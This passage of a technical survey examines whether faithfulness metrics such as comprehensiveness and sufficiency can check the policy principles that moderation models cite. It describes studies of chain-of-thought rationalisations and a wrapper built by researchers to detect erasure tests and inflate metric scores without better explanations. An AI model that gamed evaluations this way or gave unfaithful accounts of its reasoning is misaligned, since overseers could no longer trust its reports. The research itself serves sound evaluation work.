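Comprehensiveness and sufficiency came first and second for both models. Monotonicity was nearly as good, but it needs more runs as the text gets longer, and it took 193 on long film reviews. Chan and colleagues recommend the two ERASER scores for this reason.

The 8.1% in the last row is low largely because ties count as failures. Erasing one token seldom flips a verdict, so both explanations usually score 0. The other 91.9% of pairs are therefore mostly ties, not cases where the metric preferred random numbers. Any score that records only flips has this weakness on single cases.

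The metrics also gave conflicting rankings. For the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", sufficiency ranked word omission first of four explanations and LIME last, while the metric based on the fraction of tokens swapped those two. Diagnosticity can't show which metric is right in such a case, because neither explanation is random.

### What a random opponent can't show

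A diagnosticity of 77% is modest for a comparison with random numbers. In almost a quarter of the pairs, comprehensiveness did not score an explanation derived from the model higher than a random one. A platform needs to make much finer distinctions, such as whether the address or the threat drove a removal. The bound of $\varepsilon$ limits the effect of mislabeled pairs, but it doesn't make comparisons with random numbers representative of comparisons between two serious explanations.

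Some of the labels may be wrong, too. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large family of explanation methods can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a model behaves. The family includes integrated gradients, which Chan and colleagues used to generate their "more faithful" explanations. The theorem shows that such failures are possible for fairly ordinary models, but not how often they occur. $\varepsilon$ is small only if failures are rare, and nobody has measured their frequency. The obvious way is to count how often real explanations lose to random ones on an erasure score, as Basu and Chakraborty did, but that assumes the score is valid.

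The design also favours metrics that resemble the explanation methods. Word omission and comprehensiveness both use the fall in confidence after an erasure, so they agree partly by construction, much like LIME's advantage on the ERASER scores. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, repeat the general complaint that erasure metrics mostly measure how similar an explanation method is to the metric.

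### Soft erasure

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) tries to improve the two scores. Ordinary erasure treats all the tokens in a rationale alike, even if the explanation gives one an importance of 0.9 and another 0.3. It also produces the unfamiliar inputs that critics object to. The paper's alternative, soft erasure, partially erases every token by an amount that depends on its importance.

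A model represents each token as a list of numbers, $x_i$. Soft erasure multiplies this list, entry by entry, by a random list of zeros and ones:

$$x_i' = x_i \odot e_i, \qquad e_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q)$$

The probability $q$ of keeping each entry is the token's importance $a_i$ for soft sufficiency and $1 - a_i$ for soft comprehensiveness. If the street name has an importance of 0.9, soft comprehensiveness sets about 90% of its entries to zero, while a word with an importance of 0.1 loses about 10%. The scores then compare the model's confidence before and after, as usual.

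Zhao and Aletras measured diagnosticity on four datasets with five explanation methods:

| Score | Ordinary erasure | Soft erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.394 | 0.529 |
| Sufficiency | 0.349 | 0.462 |

Soft erasure was better on average, but soft comprehensiveness did slightly worse than the ordinary version on a reading comprehension task, and soft sufficiency did worse on news articles.

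The scores themselves are more striking than the improvement, since three of the four are below 0.5 and the best is barely above it. Different datasets can't fully explain why they are lower than Chan and colleagues' results, because both teams tested BERT on the same film-review sentences and news articles. On the film reviews, comprehensiveness scored 75% in the earlier study and 0.409 in the later one. Zhao and Aletras don't fully explain the difference. Ties may account for some of it, because their normalised scores set every negative difference to zero and only a strict win counts. Their five methods also leave out LIME and word omission, the two that most resemble erasure.

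In one of the paper's examples, the random explanation may have been better than the real one. An explanation method called DeepLIFT repeatedly picked the same few words of a medical abstract, including "from" and "in", while the random selection covered more of the text and got a slightly higher comprehensiveness score, 0.853 against 0.813. If the random selection did contain more of what the model used, the metric was right to score it higher, and it was wrong to label it the worse explanation. Low diagnosticity can therefore reflect bad metrics or bad explanations, and this design can't separate the two. Either way, a score that is higher for the real explanation in 35% to 53% of pairs is no basis for judging a single removal notice.

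Zhao and Aletras found that longer rationales tend to get better scores but lower diagnosticity, since a long enough random selection will include some of the evidence by luck. A moderation model that cites half the post would score well, but the test would be much less able to tell good citations from bad ones.

Soft erasure adds little when testing cited principles in any case. A model that cites the privacy clause doesn't rate the importance of each word in it. The citation is most naturally read as giving the clause an importance of 1 and everything else 0. Every $q$ is then 0 or 1, and soft erasure becomes ordinary erasure with zeros as the replacement.

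### Models whose reasons are known

A better test would use explanations already known to be faithful or unfaithful. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) creates them by editing facts stored in a model. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", it uses two edited copies of a model, one in which she is a researcher and one in which she is a lawyer. Both copies answer "no", but for different reasons, so the explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. For the first copy, a good metric should score that explanation above "Rihanna is a lawyer". A metric's causal diagnosticity is the share of such pairs in which it scores the faithful explanation higher.

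A test of cited principles also needs to hold the answer fixed while changing the reason. Zaman and Srivastava's counting task does this. A normal model should answer two when asked how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits, and so should a model edited to treat countertops as fruits and grapes as furniture.

They made most of their edits by stating the new fact in the prompt, and repeated three of the four tasks with a method that changes the model's weights. They wrote the explanations to match the edits and tested seven metrics, all designed for explanations in sentences. The seven did not include comprehensiveness or sufficiency, but two are similar to them. The early answering metric cuts off part of the chain of thought, and the filler tokens metric replaces all of it with dots. Under both, a larger change in the model's confidence is taken as a sign of faithfulness.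 The table shows the results for metrics that apply to chains of thought, with Qwen 2.5 7B before the slash and Gemma 2 9B after it.

| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogy | Counting | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Filler tokens | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
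| Paraphrasing | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |

CC-SHAP checks whether the same parts of the input contribute to the answer and to the explanation. Paraphrasing, which gives higher scores when the model's confidence stays stable, was the only metric above 0.5 in all eight cells. It was significantly above 0.5 in five of them, but never exceeded 0.61 in this comparison. The two metrics related to erasure were inconsistent. Filler tokens identified the right explanation in 82% of the fact-checking pairs for one model and 28% for the other. Zaman and Srivastava suspect that cut-off explanations are a problem because they are unfamiliar inputs to the model.

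The edits didn't always work. After a successful edit, the model should usually assign a higher probability to the matching explanation than to the other one. It almost always did for fact-checking, but it did so less than half the time for analogies, where the edits contradicted famous facts such as which city is a country's capital. The analogy results are therefore weak evidence about the metrics, but failed edits don't explain the metrics' poor results on fact-checking.

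Larger models gave no consistent improvement. On the counting task, the result for paraphrasing rose from 0.741 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 0.936 with a 72-billion-parameter one, but on analogies it fell from 0.711 to 0.396. Scores that use the change in probability did far better than scores that record only whether the answer changed. For filler tokens on fact-checking, the results were 0.824 and 0.008 respectively, again because of ties.

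Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, establish a model's reasons without editing. They designed tasks in which the output shows which intermediate steps the model must have computed, and used these to label 3,066 chains of thought from ten models as faithful or unfaithful. Most metrics scored close to chance, which is 0.5. The best scored 0.70 for whole chains, and another scored 0.59 for single steps. Neither worked in both settings, and both took a lot of computation.

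A comparison with expert labels gave a similar result. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, tested a metric that deletes each step of a chain of thought in turn and averages the change in the answer's probability. Against human labels it scored 0.349 on the same scale, so reversing its scores would have matched the labels better. When the answer was correct, chains that people judged faithful averaged 0.230 on the metric, and chains they judged to be rationalisations averaged 0.405. Angdembay and colleagues think that a model that has solved a problem can work out the missing step again, while a rationalisation fails without it.

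Jacovi and Goldberg would object to the human labels, and the inversion could partly reflect people mistaking plausible reasoning for faithful reasoning. But this is less likely to explain the whole effect, because the inversion also appeared in chains where Angdembay and colleagues had planted a hint and could check that it changed the answer. Their account fits moderation well. If the model can infer from the rest of its reasoning that the address breaks a rule, deleting the sentence that cites the privacy clause may not change the decision, even if the model relied on that sentence the first time.

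### Adversarial sensitivity

Manna and Sett propose a criterion that avoids erasure. They look for an adversarial example, which is a small change to the input that flips the model's verdict, such as a synonym, a misspelling or a different place name. They reason that if two nearly identical texts get different verdicts, the model must have processed them differently, and a faithful explanation should change too. Adversarial sensitivity is the average distance between the two explanations:

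$$d = 1 - \frac{\tau + 1}{2}$$

Here $\tau$ is the correlation between the two importance rankings. Identical rankings give a distance of 0, unrelated ones give 0.5 and reversed ones give 1.

The study of adversarial sensitivity tested six explanation methods on three datasets. LIME and SHAP did well on both adversarial sensitivity and the erasure scores, but the order of other methods changed between the two. On film reviews with BERT, plain gradients had a comprehensiveness of 0.36, compared with 0.22 for gradients multiplied by the input. The order was reversed for adversarial sensitivity, where plain gradients scored between 0.04 and 0.18, depending on the type of change, and the multiplied version scored between 0.66 and 0.86.

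Manna and Sett call their test necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. It isn't sufficient because random numbers drawn afresh for each text would score about 0.5, well above plain gradients and about the same as integrated gradients, which scored 0.52 to 0.55. Treating the test as necessary can also be unfair to faithful explanations. Suppose a misspelt street name flips the moderation model from "remove" to "keep". The street name decided both verdicts, so an explanation that ranks it first both times may be faithful, yet it would score poorly. Manna and Sett require the model to be at least 70% confident in the new verdict, which excludes most near-ties but not this case. Their test is more useful for raising doubts about a method than for choosing between erasure scores.

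### Better scores without better explanations

A metric that passed all of these tests could still fail once developers tried to do well on it. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) showed this for sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Researchers gamed both metrics by exploiting the fact that inputs with erased text look unusual. They trained a detector to recognise whether a text is intact, consists only of a rationale, or has had its rationale removed, and used it in a wrapper around an existing classifier. For an intact text, the wrapper passes on the classifier's normal output. It reports full confidence in the original verdict for a rationale alone, and zero confidence for a text without its rationale.

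On the post with the address, a perfect wrapper would still give "remove" a probability of 0.92 and still cite the address. Comprehensiveness would rise from 0.37 to 0.92, and sufficiency would improve from 0.12 to −0.08. These are the best possible scores. Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness cancels the confidence on the whole post and leaves

$$m(r)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

which can't exceed 1, and here it is exactly 1.

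Hsia and colleagues' detectors were imperfect but good enough to raise the scores. For attention-based explanations of film reviews, the wrapper raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions on intact reviews. Random explanations scored 0.65 with the wrapper, compared with 0.38 for LIME, the best real method without it. On average, the combined score rose from 0.14 to 0.78.

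The wrapped model's confidence does collapse when the rationale is missing, but only when the detector recognises a test. Even if the scores measure this collapse correctly, they don't show why the model removes ordinary posts. A platform could make this trick harder by deleting whole sentences, because a detector would struggle to tell the normal-looking posts that remain from real ones.

Hase and colleagues' remedy of training on erased text doesn't rule out gaming either. Hsia and colleagues also attacked EVAL-X, a set of metrics that use a separate evaluator trained on randomly masked texts. For each review, they found the words that most often accompany the classifier's predicted label in the training data and presented those words as the explanation. With 100 words, the evaluator recovered the right label 92.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the classifier on full reviews. The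 moderation equivalent would be a system that first decides to remove a post and then cites whichever phrase in it most often appears in removed posts.

*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) points out that a score may be valid for the systems on which researchers first checked it but lose that validity as developers build new systems to raise it. This can happen without anyone cheating. Sun and colleagues (2026) found that training on one metric often worsened another, which suggests that the concern also applies to language models' written reasoning.

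### What a test with a known rule would need

None of the diagnosticity results above concerns a moral rule or a policy clause. Whether Rihanna is a lawyer is a single fact, while a privacy clause has a scope and exceptions, and the model has to apply it to a case. A metric that works for single facts could therefore fail for rules and clauses.

To validate a test of cited principles, researchers could build two moderation models that both remove the post with the address and both cite the privacy clause. They would train the first to remove home addresses only when the policy forbids them, and the second to remove them whatever the policy. A valid metric should give the first model's citation a better score. They could also train a model to act on threats alone, show it the post that contains both a threat and an address, and check whether the metric gives a harassment citation a better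 score than a privacy citation. The test posts would have to include some that the models keep by default, so that the clause's effect is visible.

*Breaking the Chain* (2026) comes fairly close to this design. A model writes an intermediate structure before it decides, and a fixed function computes the decision that structure implies. The researchers then edit the structure and check whether the model's decision matches what the edited version implies. In content moderation, the structure might be a checklist that records whether the post contains a private address and whether an exception applies. But the study uses this set-up to test models, and validating a metric requires models whose reliance on the rule is already known.

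It is difficult to establish that a model relies on the clause. If researchers do so by swapping the clause and checking whether the verdict changes, they can't then use the same model as independent evidence that such swaps detect reliance. They would need some other guarantee, such as ordinary software that applies the clause to facts the model extracts, but that system would be less like the models platforms use.

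Tests on artificial cases can also mislead. Angdembay and colleagues trained simple classifiers on models' internal activity to detect unfaithful reasoning. When they produced the unfaithful examples by instructing a model to answer first and justify afterwards, the classifiers detected these easily but failed on cases that human annotators had labelled. Classifiers trained instead on answers changed by a planted hint transferred in some settings. A model deliberately trained to ignore the privacy clause might likewise be easier to detect than one that learned to ignore it by accident.

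There seems to be no published benchmark that plants a moral rule or policy clause in a model and then checks whether sufficiency, comprehensiveness or a rule swap detects it. For now, the case for using these scores on cited principles rests on the logic of the intervention and on controls, and there is little direct evidence that the scores identify the right principle.

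## What should be erased when the rationale is a principle

DeYoung and colleagues designed sufficiency and comprehensiveness for rationales that are part of the text a model classifies, such as a street address in a post. A privacy principle isn't part of the post. Suppose the moderation model writes "the post gives a private home address, which the privacy clause forbids" and then answers "remove". To erase the stated reason, a researcher could delete the address from the post, the clause from the policy, or the quoted sentence from the model's reasoning. Each deletion tests a different claim, and the same verdict can get very different scores depending on which one the researcher chooses.

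*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) required models to name the element of a post that triggered their decision and, separately, to quote the exact policy text behind it. Verbatim quotes are useful for erasure because they show exactly which words to delete.

The adapted formulas use the policy $P$, the case $c$ and the reasoning $z$ that the model writes before its verdict. The cited clause $r$ is part of $P$, the cited facts $f$ are part of $c$, and the sentence $s$ that states the principle is part of $z$. As before, $m(\cdot)_j$ is the probability of the original verdict $j$.

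| What the researcher erases or keeps | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in the case | $m(P,c)_j - m(P,\,c \setminus f)_j$ | $m(P,c)_j - m(P,f)_j$ |
| Clause in the policy | $m(P,c)_j - m(P \setminus r,\,c)_j$ | $m(P,c)_j - m(r,c)_j$ |
| Sentence in the reasoning | $m(P,c,z)_j - m(P,c,\,z \setminus s)_j$ | $m(P,c,z)_j - m(P,c,s)_j$ |

If the model reasons before it answers, it has to write new reasoning after the researcher erases a fact or a clause. The old reasoning would still mention the address or the privacy clause, which would put the erased information back into the input.

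### The facts in the case

Under this policy, high comprehensiveness for the address means that the verdict depended on the address, and a sufficiency near zero means that the address was enough for the verdict. Neither score measures what the policy contributed, because the policy is the same in every run.

Researchers have scored moderation classifiers in this way for years. For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab. Three annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified a hateful or offensive label. The highlights averaged about 5.5 tokens in posts averaging 23, so they used the five top-ranked tokens as the rationale. They tested BERT with ordinary training and with extra training that pushed its attention weights towards the highlights.

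| Training | Ranking | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Agreement with highlights (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Attention | 0.447 | 0.057 | 0.497 |
| Labels only | LIME | 0.436 | 0.008 | 0.468 |
| Labels and highlights | Attention | 0.424 | 0.160 | 0.411 |
| Labels and highlights | LIME | 0.500 | 0.004 | 0.452 |

With the extra training, the five tokens that LIME ranked highest were almost enough for the prediction alone, and erasing them lowered its probability by 0.5 on average. These are good scores, but the results include no random control. Five tokens are more than a fifth of an average post, so some of the drop may come from damage to the text. Training on human highlights improved both LIME scores but slightly reduced LIME's agreement with the highlights, another case in which faithfulness improved while plausibility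 declined.

The dataset's labels are noisy. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) reports annotator agreement of 0.42 for labels and 0.49 for highlights, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed 597 test posts that a model had apparently misclassified and found 335 problematic, including posts labelled "normal" that insulted people for their identity. This noise makes accuracy and agreement with highlights harder to interpret, but it affects the erasure scores less because they use the model's own prediction, right or wrong.

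If a principle has several conditions, a researcher can check whether the scores fit its structure. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) uses the example "I hate women". Hate speech requires both abuse and a protected group as its target. A classifier that has learned this should need the word "women" to call the sentence hateful, since "I hate oranges" is harmless, but the word alone should not be enough.

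Their necessity score corresponds to comprehensiveness. A high sufficiency score means that the word is enough for the prediction, the reverse of ERASER's scale. To calculate the scores, they mask random sets of words, fill the gaps with a language model and record how the classifier's predictions change. They trained the language model only on harmless text so that it would seldom add new abuse. A platform could similarly train a language model on posts that it left up, so that the model would be less likely to replace an erased address with another.

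Balkır and colleagues trained six BERT classifiers, using three datasets and two labels, "hate" and the broader "abuse". They scored the words "women" and "Muslims" in plainly hateful test sentences, and counted how often each classifier wrongly flagged neutral or friendly sentences about the same groups. The table gives some of the results, with each classifier named after its training data.

| Classifier | Word | Necessity | Sufficiency (higher means the word is closer to being enough) | Harmless sentences flagged |
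|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | women | 0.82 | 0.29 | 2% |
| Founta, hate | Muslims | 0.89 | 0.81 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | Muslims | 0.83 | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | women | 0.96 | 0.71 | 36% |
| Vidgen, hate | Muslims | 0.97 | 0.88 | 82% |

Necessity is high in every row, so comprehensiveness alone would barely distinguish a classifier that flags 2% of harmless sentences from one that flags 82%. Sufficiency does distinguish them, but the evidence is limited because it covers only six classifiers and two words, and higher sufficiency doesn't always go with more harmless sentences being flagged. The Vidgen abuse classifier had lower sufficiency for "women" than the Vidgen hate classifier (0.64 compared with 0.71) but flagged more harmless sentences (42% compared with 36%).

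A single importance score can also hide the difference. SHAP gave "Muslims" almost the same average importance in the Founta and Davidson abuse classifiers (0.39 and 0.37), although the Founta classifier flagged 78% of the harmless sentences and the Davidson classifier flagged 22%.

When a principle has several conditions, a fact that looks perfectly sufficient on its own can be a warning sign. The privacy clause covers private homes. If "14 Mill Lane" is enough for the model to remove a post whether the rest of it describes a home or a café, the model is probably reacting to street addresses in general.

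*Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to law and to longer rationales, using about 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The models read the numbered paragraphs of facts, selected about 30% of them and predicted which of 40 articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the applicants had accused a state of violating.

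Their best model had a sufficiency of 0.040 and a comprehensiveness of 0.204. Its predictions scored 72.8 out of 100 on the full text, 70.5 on the selected paragraphs and 55.9 on the paragraphs it had left out. A random classifier scored 30.8, so the leftover paragraphs still contained a lot of evidence.

Several choices make these scores hard to compare with ERASER's. Chalkidis and colleagues calculated them only for the articles that applicants actually invoked, so articles the model predicted by mistake don't count. They also trained the best model to make better predictions from its own selection than from a random one, which is close to training on the test. They acknowledge that the model's representation of each paragraph probably contains some information from the others, so hiding a paragraph may not hide all its content.

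Their reading of the selected paragraphs showed that the models treated mentions of health problems and medical examinations as support for Article 3, which prohibits torture, even without concrete evidence of a violation. An explanation that points to a medical examination could be faithful to such a model, but it would also show that the model is using a cue that often accompanies torture claims instead of applying the prohibition itself.

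### Why the right facts are not enough

A model can rely on the right facts without relying on the principle. The address could lead to removal because the model applied the privacy clause, because it learned from past decisions to remove addresses, or because it treats addresses as a sign of harassment. Erasing the address could lower the probability of "remove" by the same amount in all three cases.

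Sadhu and colleagues give an example from data protection. A company has kept personal data for 400 days, although the rule requires deletion within 90. A guard model flags the case, but it also flags it when an unrelated rule replaces the 90-day one. The figure of 400 days might get excellent scores as a rationale, even though the 90-day limit had no effect on the decision.

Training a model to notice the decisive facts doesn't show that it follows the rule either. *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* (2026) describes a model that chooses an action under a stated rule. Its developers trained it on pairs of situations in which changing one condition, such as whether an exception applies, changes the correct action. On rules held out from training, the share of pairs in which it got both situations right rose from about 0.3 to 0.987. The researchers still decline to call this rule-following,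 because the model could have learned a pattern of decisions. They say the decisive control is to hold the facts fixed and change only the rule, which they have not yet done.

The same facts can also lead to different verdicts under different principles. *AdaGuard* gives the example of an AI agent that tries to use a tool and fails. The attempt breaks a rule against attempting the operation but not a rule against completing it. Changing the rule can show which of the two a guard applied, but erasing the attempt from the record can't.

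### The clause in the supplied policy

A platform can delete the privacy clause only if the clause is in the prompt. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) uses the term policy-as-prompt for this set-up, in which a general-purpose language model receives the moderation policy as a plain-language instruction and applies it to each post.

Suppose the moderation model receives a policy with several clauses and the post with the home address. No other clause applies to the post. The probabilities of "remove" are as follows:

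| Policy in the prompt | Probability of "remove" |
|---|---|
| Full policy | 0.95 |
| Full policy without the privacy clause | 0.90 |
| Privacy clause alone | 0.93 |
| No policy | 0.88 |

The clause has a comprehensiveness of 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, which is poor, and a sufficiency of 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02, which is excellent. Both scores are low because the default verdict is already "remove" with a probability of 0.88. Deleting the clause therefore changes little, and almost any clause would look sufficient, since even an empty policy would have a sufficiency of only 0.95 − 0.88 = 0.07.

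Now suppose the platform also forbids photographs of meals, and someone posts a picture of their lunch. The model gives "remove" a probability of 0.94 with this rule and 0.04 without it, so the rule has a comprehensiveness of 0.90. Hardly anyone would remove a picture of lunch without being told to, and the model's training gave it no reason to either, so the reason has to come from the prompt.

The privacy clause matches a default that was already strong, so the gap between 0.05 and 0.90 doesn't show that the model ignores the clause. This resembles the case of two overlapping clauses, except that the researcher can't delete the default to test the clause without it.

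Part of the difference is a ceiling effect, since a probability of 0.90 can rise by at most 0.10. Odds don't have this ceiling. The privacy clause raises the odds of removal from 9:1 to 19:1, which roughly doubles them, while the rule about meals raises them from 1:24 to almost 16:1, a factor of about 376. So the ceiling doesn't explain the whole difference. The model may also give the privacy clause less weight, or a clause may add little whenever the model would reach the same verdict without it. These four probabilities aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

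A platform can also normalise the scores, as Carton and colleagues do with an empty input. The whole policy raises the probability by 0.95 − 0.88 = 0.07. Normalised comprehensiveness is 0.05 / 0.07, or about 0.71, and normalised sufficiency is 1 − 0.02 / 0.07, also about 0.71. The privacy clause therefore accounts for most of the policy's effect, although that effect is small. If the probability without the clause were 0.91 instead of 0.90, normalised comprehensiveness would drop to 0.57, so the platform should publish the raw figures too.

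A fall of 0.05 could also be noise. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that rewording a policy without changing its meaning flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the models' normal variation. A researcher can reword the full policy several times and check whether deleting the clause changes the probability more than rewording does.

For a single clause, high comprehensiveness is evidence that the clause made a difference to this verdict, if controls rule out the effects of a shorter or stranger prompt. Low comprehensiveness is evidence only that the model could reach the verdict without the clause. A sufficiency near zero is informative only if the verdict is much less probable with no policy. If sufficiency is poor, the model probably needed another part of the policy to reach the verdict, such as a definition of private information.

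### When deletion changes the correct verdict

If someone deletes "gorgeous" from a positive film review, the reviewer still liked the film, so the correct label stays the same but the model has less evidence for it. Deleting a policy clause is different because the clause partly determines which verdict is correct. Without the privacy clause, the post with the address may no longer break any rule, and a model that follows the policy should then answer "keep".

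*AdaGuard* makes this explicit by defining the correct answer as a function of the policy and the case. In the notation used above, it is the set of clauses that the case breaks:

$$V(P,c) = \{r \in P : c \text{ breaks } r\}$$

If the privacy clause is no longer in $P$, it can't be in this set. *SingGuard* (2026) uses the same idea in training. It edits rules, for example by widening them or adding exemptions, and then works out the correct label again under the edited rules. The *LPG* test that deletes only the violated rule also depends on this idea.

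The researcher can therefore check whether the new verdict is correct as well as how far the confidence fell. In the lunch photograph example, the model gives "remove" a probability of 0.04 without the rule about meals, and "keep" is correct. In the address example, it still gives "remove" a probability of 0.90 without the privacy clause, although the remaining clauses allow the post. If the policy is meant to be complete, that is an error, and the low comprehensiveness score then shows that the model would keep removing addresses after the platform repealed its ban.

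But a platform may want a model to use its judgement when no clause applies, and removing a stranger's home address would then be reasonable. The researcher can make the correct verdict after the deletion clear by adding an instruction such as "Keep any post that no clause forbids" to every version of the prompt. The instruction may also weaken the default, so the scores will describe the moderation model only if the platform uses the same instruction in practice.

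The correct verdict is harder to work out when clauses depend on one another. In *RuleSafe-VL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided the public policies of major platforms into 93 basic rules and labelled 92 relations between them. The table illustrates their four kinds of relation with invented privacy rules.

| Relation | Rule that the researcher deletes | Effect on the rest of the policy |
|---|---|---|
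| Override | An exception for appeals to find a missing person | The ban on home addresses now covers these appeals |
| Gating | A condition that the ban on naming workplaces applies only to posts that encourage harassment | The ban now covers every post that names someone's workplace |
| Threshold | A stricter standard for posts about children | The ordinary standard now applies to these posts |
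| Independent | The ban on home addresses | The ban on threats works as before |

Sufficiency tests have the same problem. Keeping only the ban on addresses deletes its exceptions, so "remove" becomes the correct verdict for a missing-person appeal that the full policy allows. Models may also misunderstand these relations. The best of the ten models Lu and colleagues tested scored 64.8 out of 100 at identifying them.

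Exceptions help separate the policy's effect from the model's default, because they can require the opposite verdict. Suppose the model has a 0.85 probability of keeping a missing-person appeal that contains an address, and erasing the exception lowers this to 0.15. The exception then has a comprehensiveness of 0.70, and erasing it also changes the correct verdict. This is much better evidence that the model uses the text of the policy than the fall of 0.05 for the ordinary post, because here the policy reversed the model's default verdict.

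### A principle that the prompt does not contain

The hate speech and human rights classifiers never receive a rule. Chalkidis and colleagues' models take only the facts of the case as input, and Article 3 is one of their possible outputs. The formula for a clause can't be applied to these systems, or to guard models with a fixed taxonomy, because their input contains no $r$ to remove.

Deleting a clause from the prompt doesn't change what the model learned in training, and neither does adding an instruction such as "ignore privacy". The instruction adds a new rule, so the test would measure how well the model follows it. Retraining the model without examples about privacy would produce a different model, the same problem ROAR has. Unlearning methods come closer to erasing the principle, but they also change the model's weights and may change other behaviour.

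The platform may not control all the instructions in the input. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* points out that a platform's moderation instructions rank below earlier layers of the prompt, and a model is supposed to follow them only if they are compatible with those layers. The 0.88 in the example is therefore the probability without the platform's policy, but the model developer's training and instructions can still influence it.

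Ordinary rule-based software has no such residue. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) describes a system that applies explicit rules to the actions of AI agents in companies. If removing one piece of evidence changes the system's decision from "allow" to "review", that piece was part of the basis for allowing the action, because the rules fully determine the decision, even for actions the system doesn't recognise.

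A researcher can test for a learned principle by varying the facts that the principle treats as important. A model that has learned something like the privacy clause should remove a private person's address, keep the address of an ambassador's official residence, and keep an appeal to find a missing person. If it had only learned to react to street names and numbers, it would remove all three. If the verdicts fit the clause and its exceptions, the model behaves as if it followed the principle, though it may have learned a different rule that gives the same verdicts in these cases.

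### The sentence in the model's reasoning

*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) extended sufficiency and comprehensiveness to explanations written in sentences, for models that handle images and text. This kind of test can show that an explanation influenced the verdict only if the explanation comes first. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, the models quoted the policy after they decided, so deleting the quotes couldn't have changed the decisions. Researchers can test such a citation only by erasing the facts or the clause it names.

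When the sentence does come first, the formula in the table holds the rest of the reasoning fixed. But later sentences may repeat the privacy clause or rely on it. A researcher can instead cut the reasoning off just before the sentence and have the model continue from there:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(P,c,z)_j - \mathbb{E}_{z'}\left[m(P,c,z_{<s},z')_j\right]$$

Here $z_{<s}$ is the reasoning before the sentence, $z'$ is a new continuation, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many continuations. The researcher discards any continuation that restates the principle. If comprehensiveness is low with the rest of the reasoning fixed but high with new continuations, the sentence probably influenced the verdict through the reasoning that followed it.

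High comprehensiveness supports the claim that the sentence affected the verdict, but the principle in it may not be responsible. "The post must come down because it breaks the privacy clause" also states the verdict, and deleting that statement could by itself lower the probability of "remove". A better test is to replace the sentence with "The post must come down" and measure the difference the reason makes. Low comprehensiveness is also ambiguous, since the model may infer the missing step from the rest of the input, as Angdembay and colleagues suggest.

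Sufficiency has the same weakness here as it does for clauses, because the policy and the post stay in the prompt. Suppose the model gives "remove" a probability of 0.95 with its full reasoning and 0.94 with none. Keeping no reasoning then has a sufficiency of 0.01, so a score near zero for the privacy sentence would be very weak evidence that the sentence can support the verdict. The test needs a case in which the reasoning clearly changes the probability. If the probability without reasoning were 0.40 and the privacy sentence alone raised it to 0.90, a sufficiency of 0.05 would be good evidence that the sentence can support the verdict.

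A second guard model called *AdaGuard*, from October 2026, makes the comparison with no reasoning part of its training. Its developers check whether the verdict is correct with and without the reasoning, and the reward depends on which of four outcomes occurs:

- The reasoning corrected a wrong verdict.
- The verdict was right either way, so the reasoning was unnecessary.
- The verdict was wrong either way.
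- The reasoning spoiled a correct verdict.

This comparison removes all the reasoning, so it can't isolate the effect of the sentence that cites the privacy clause. That sentence can matter even when the reasoning as a whole was unnecessary. For example, the model might first suggest that the resident agreed to share the address, then reject that excuse by citing the clause. Without any reasoning, it might still remove the post, but deleting only the sentence about the clause would leave the excuse in place with no rebuttal and could change the verdict to "keep".

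## Does the verdict change when the supplied rule is removed or replaced

A rule in a prompt is easy to change, and several studies from 2026 did so across hundreds or thousands of cases. Most report a flip rate, the share of cases in which the verdict changes. A flip rate is coarser than comprehensiveness because it misses any drop in confidence that doesn't change the verdict. However, it can be calculated from the printed verdicts alone, and these decide whether a post stays up.

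### Removing only the violated rule

*LPG* deleted only the rule that a conversation violated, so that "safe" became the correct verdict. It tested Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, and DynaGuard-8B, a guard model trained to apply supplied policies. Qwen3-4B switched to "safe" in 64% of cases when it answered directly and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B switched in only 36%.

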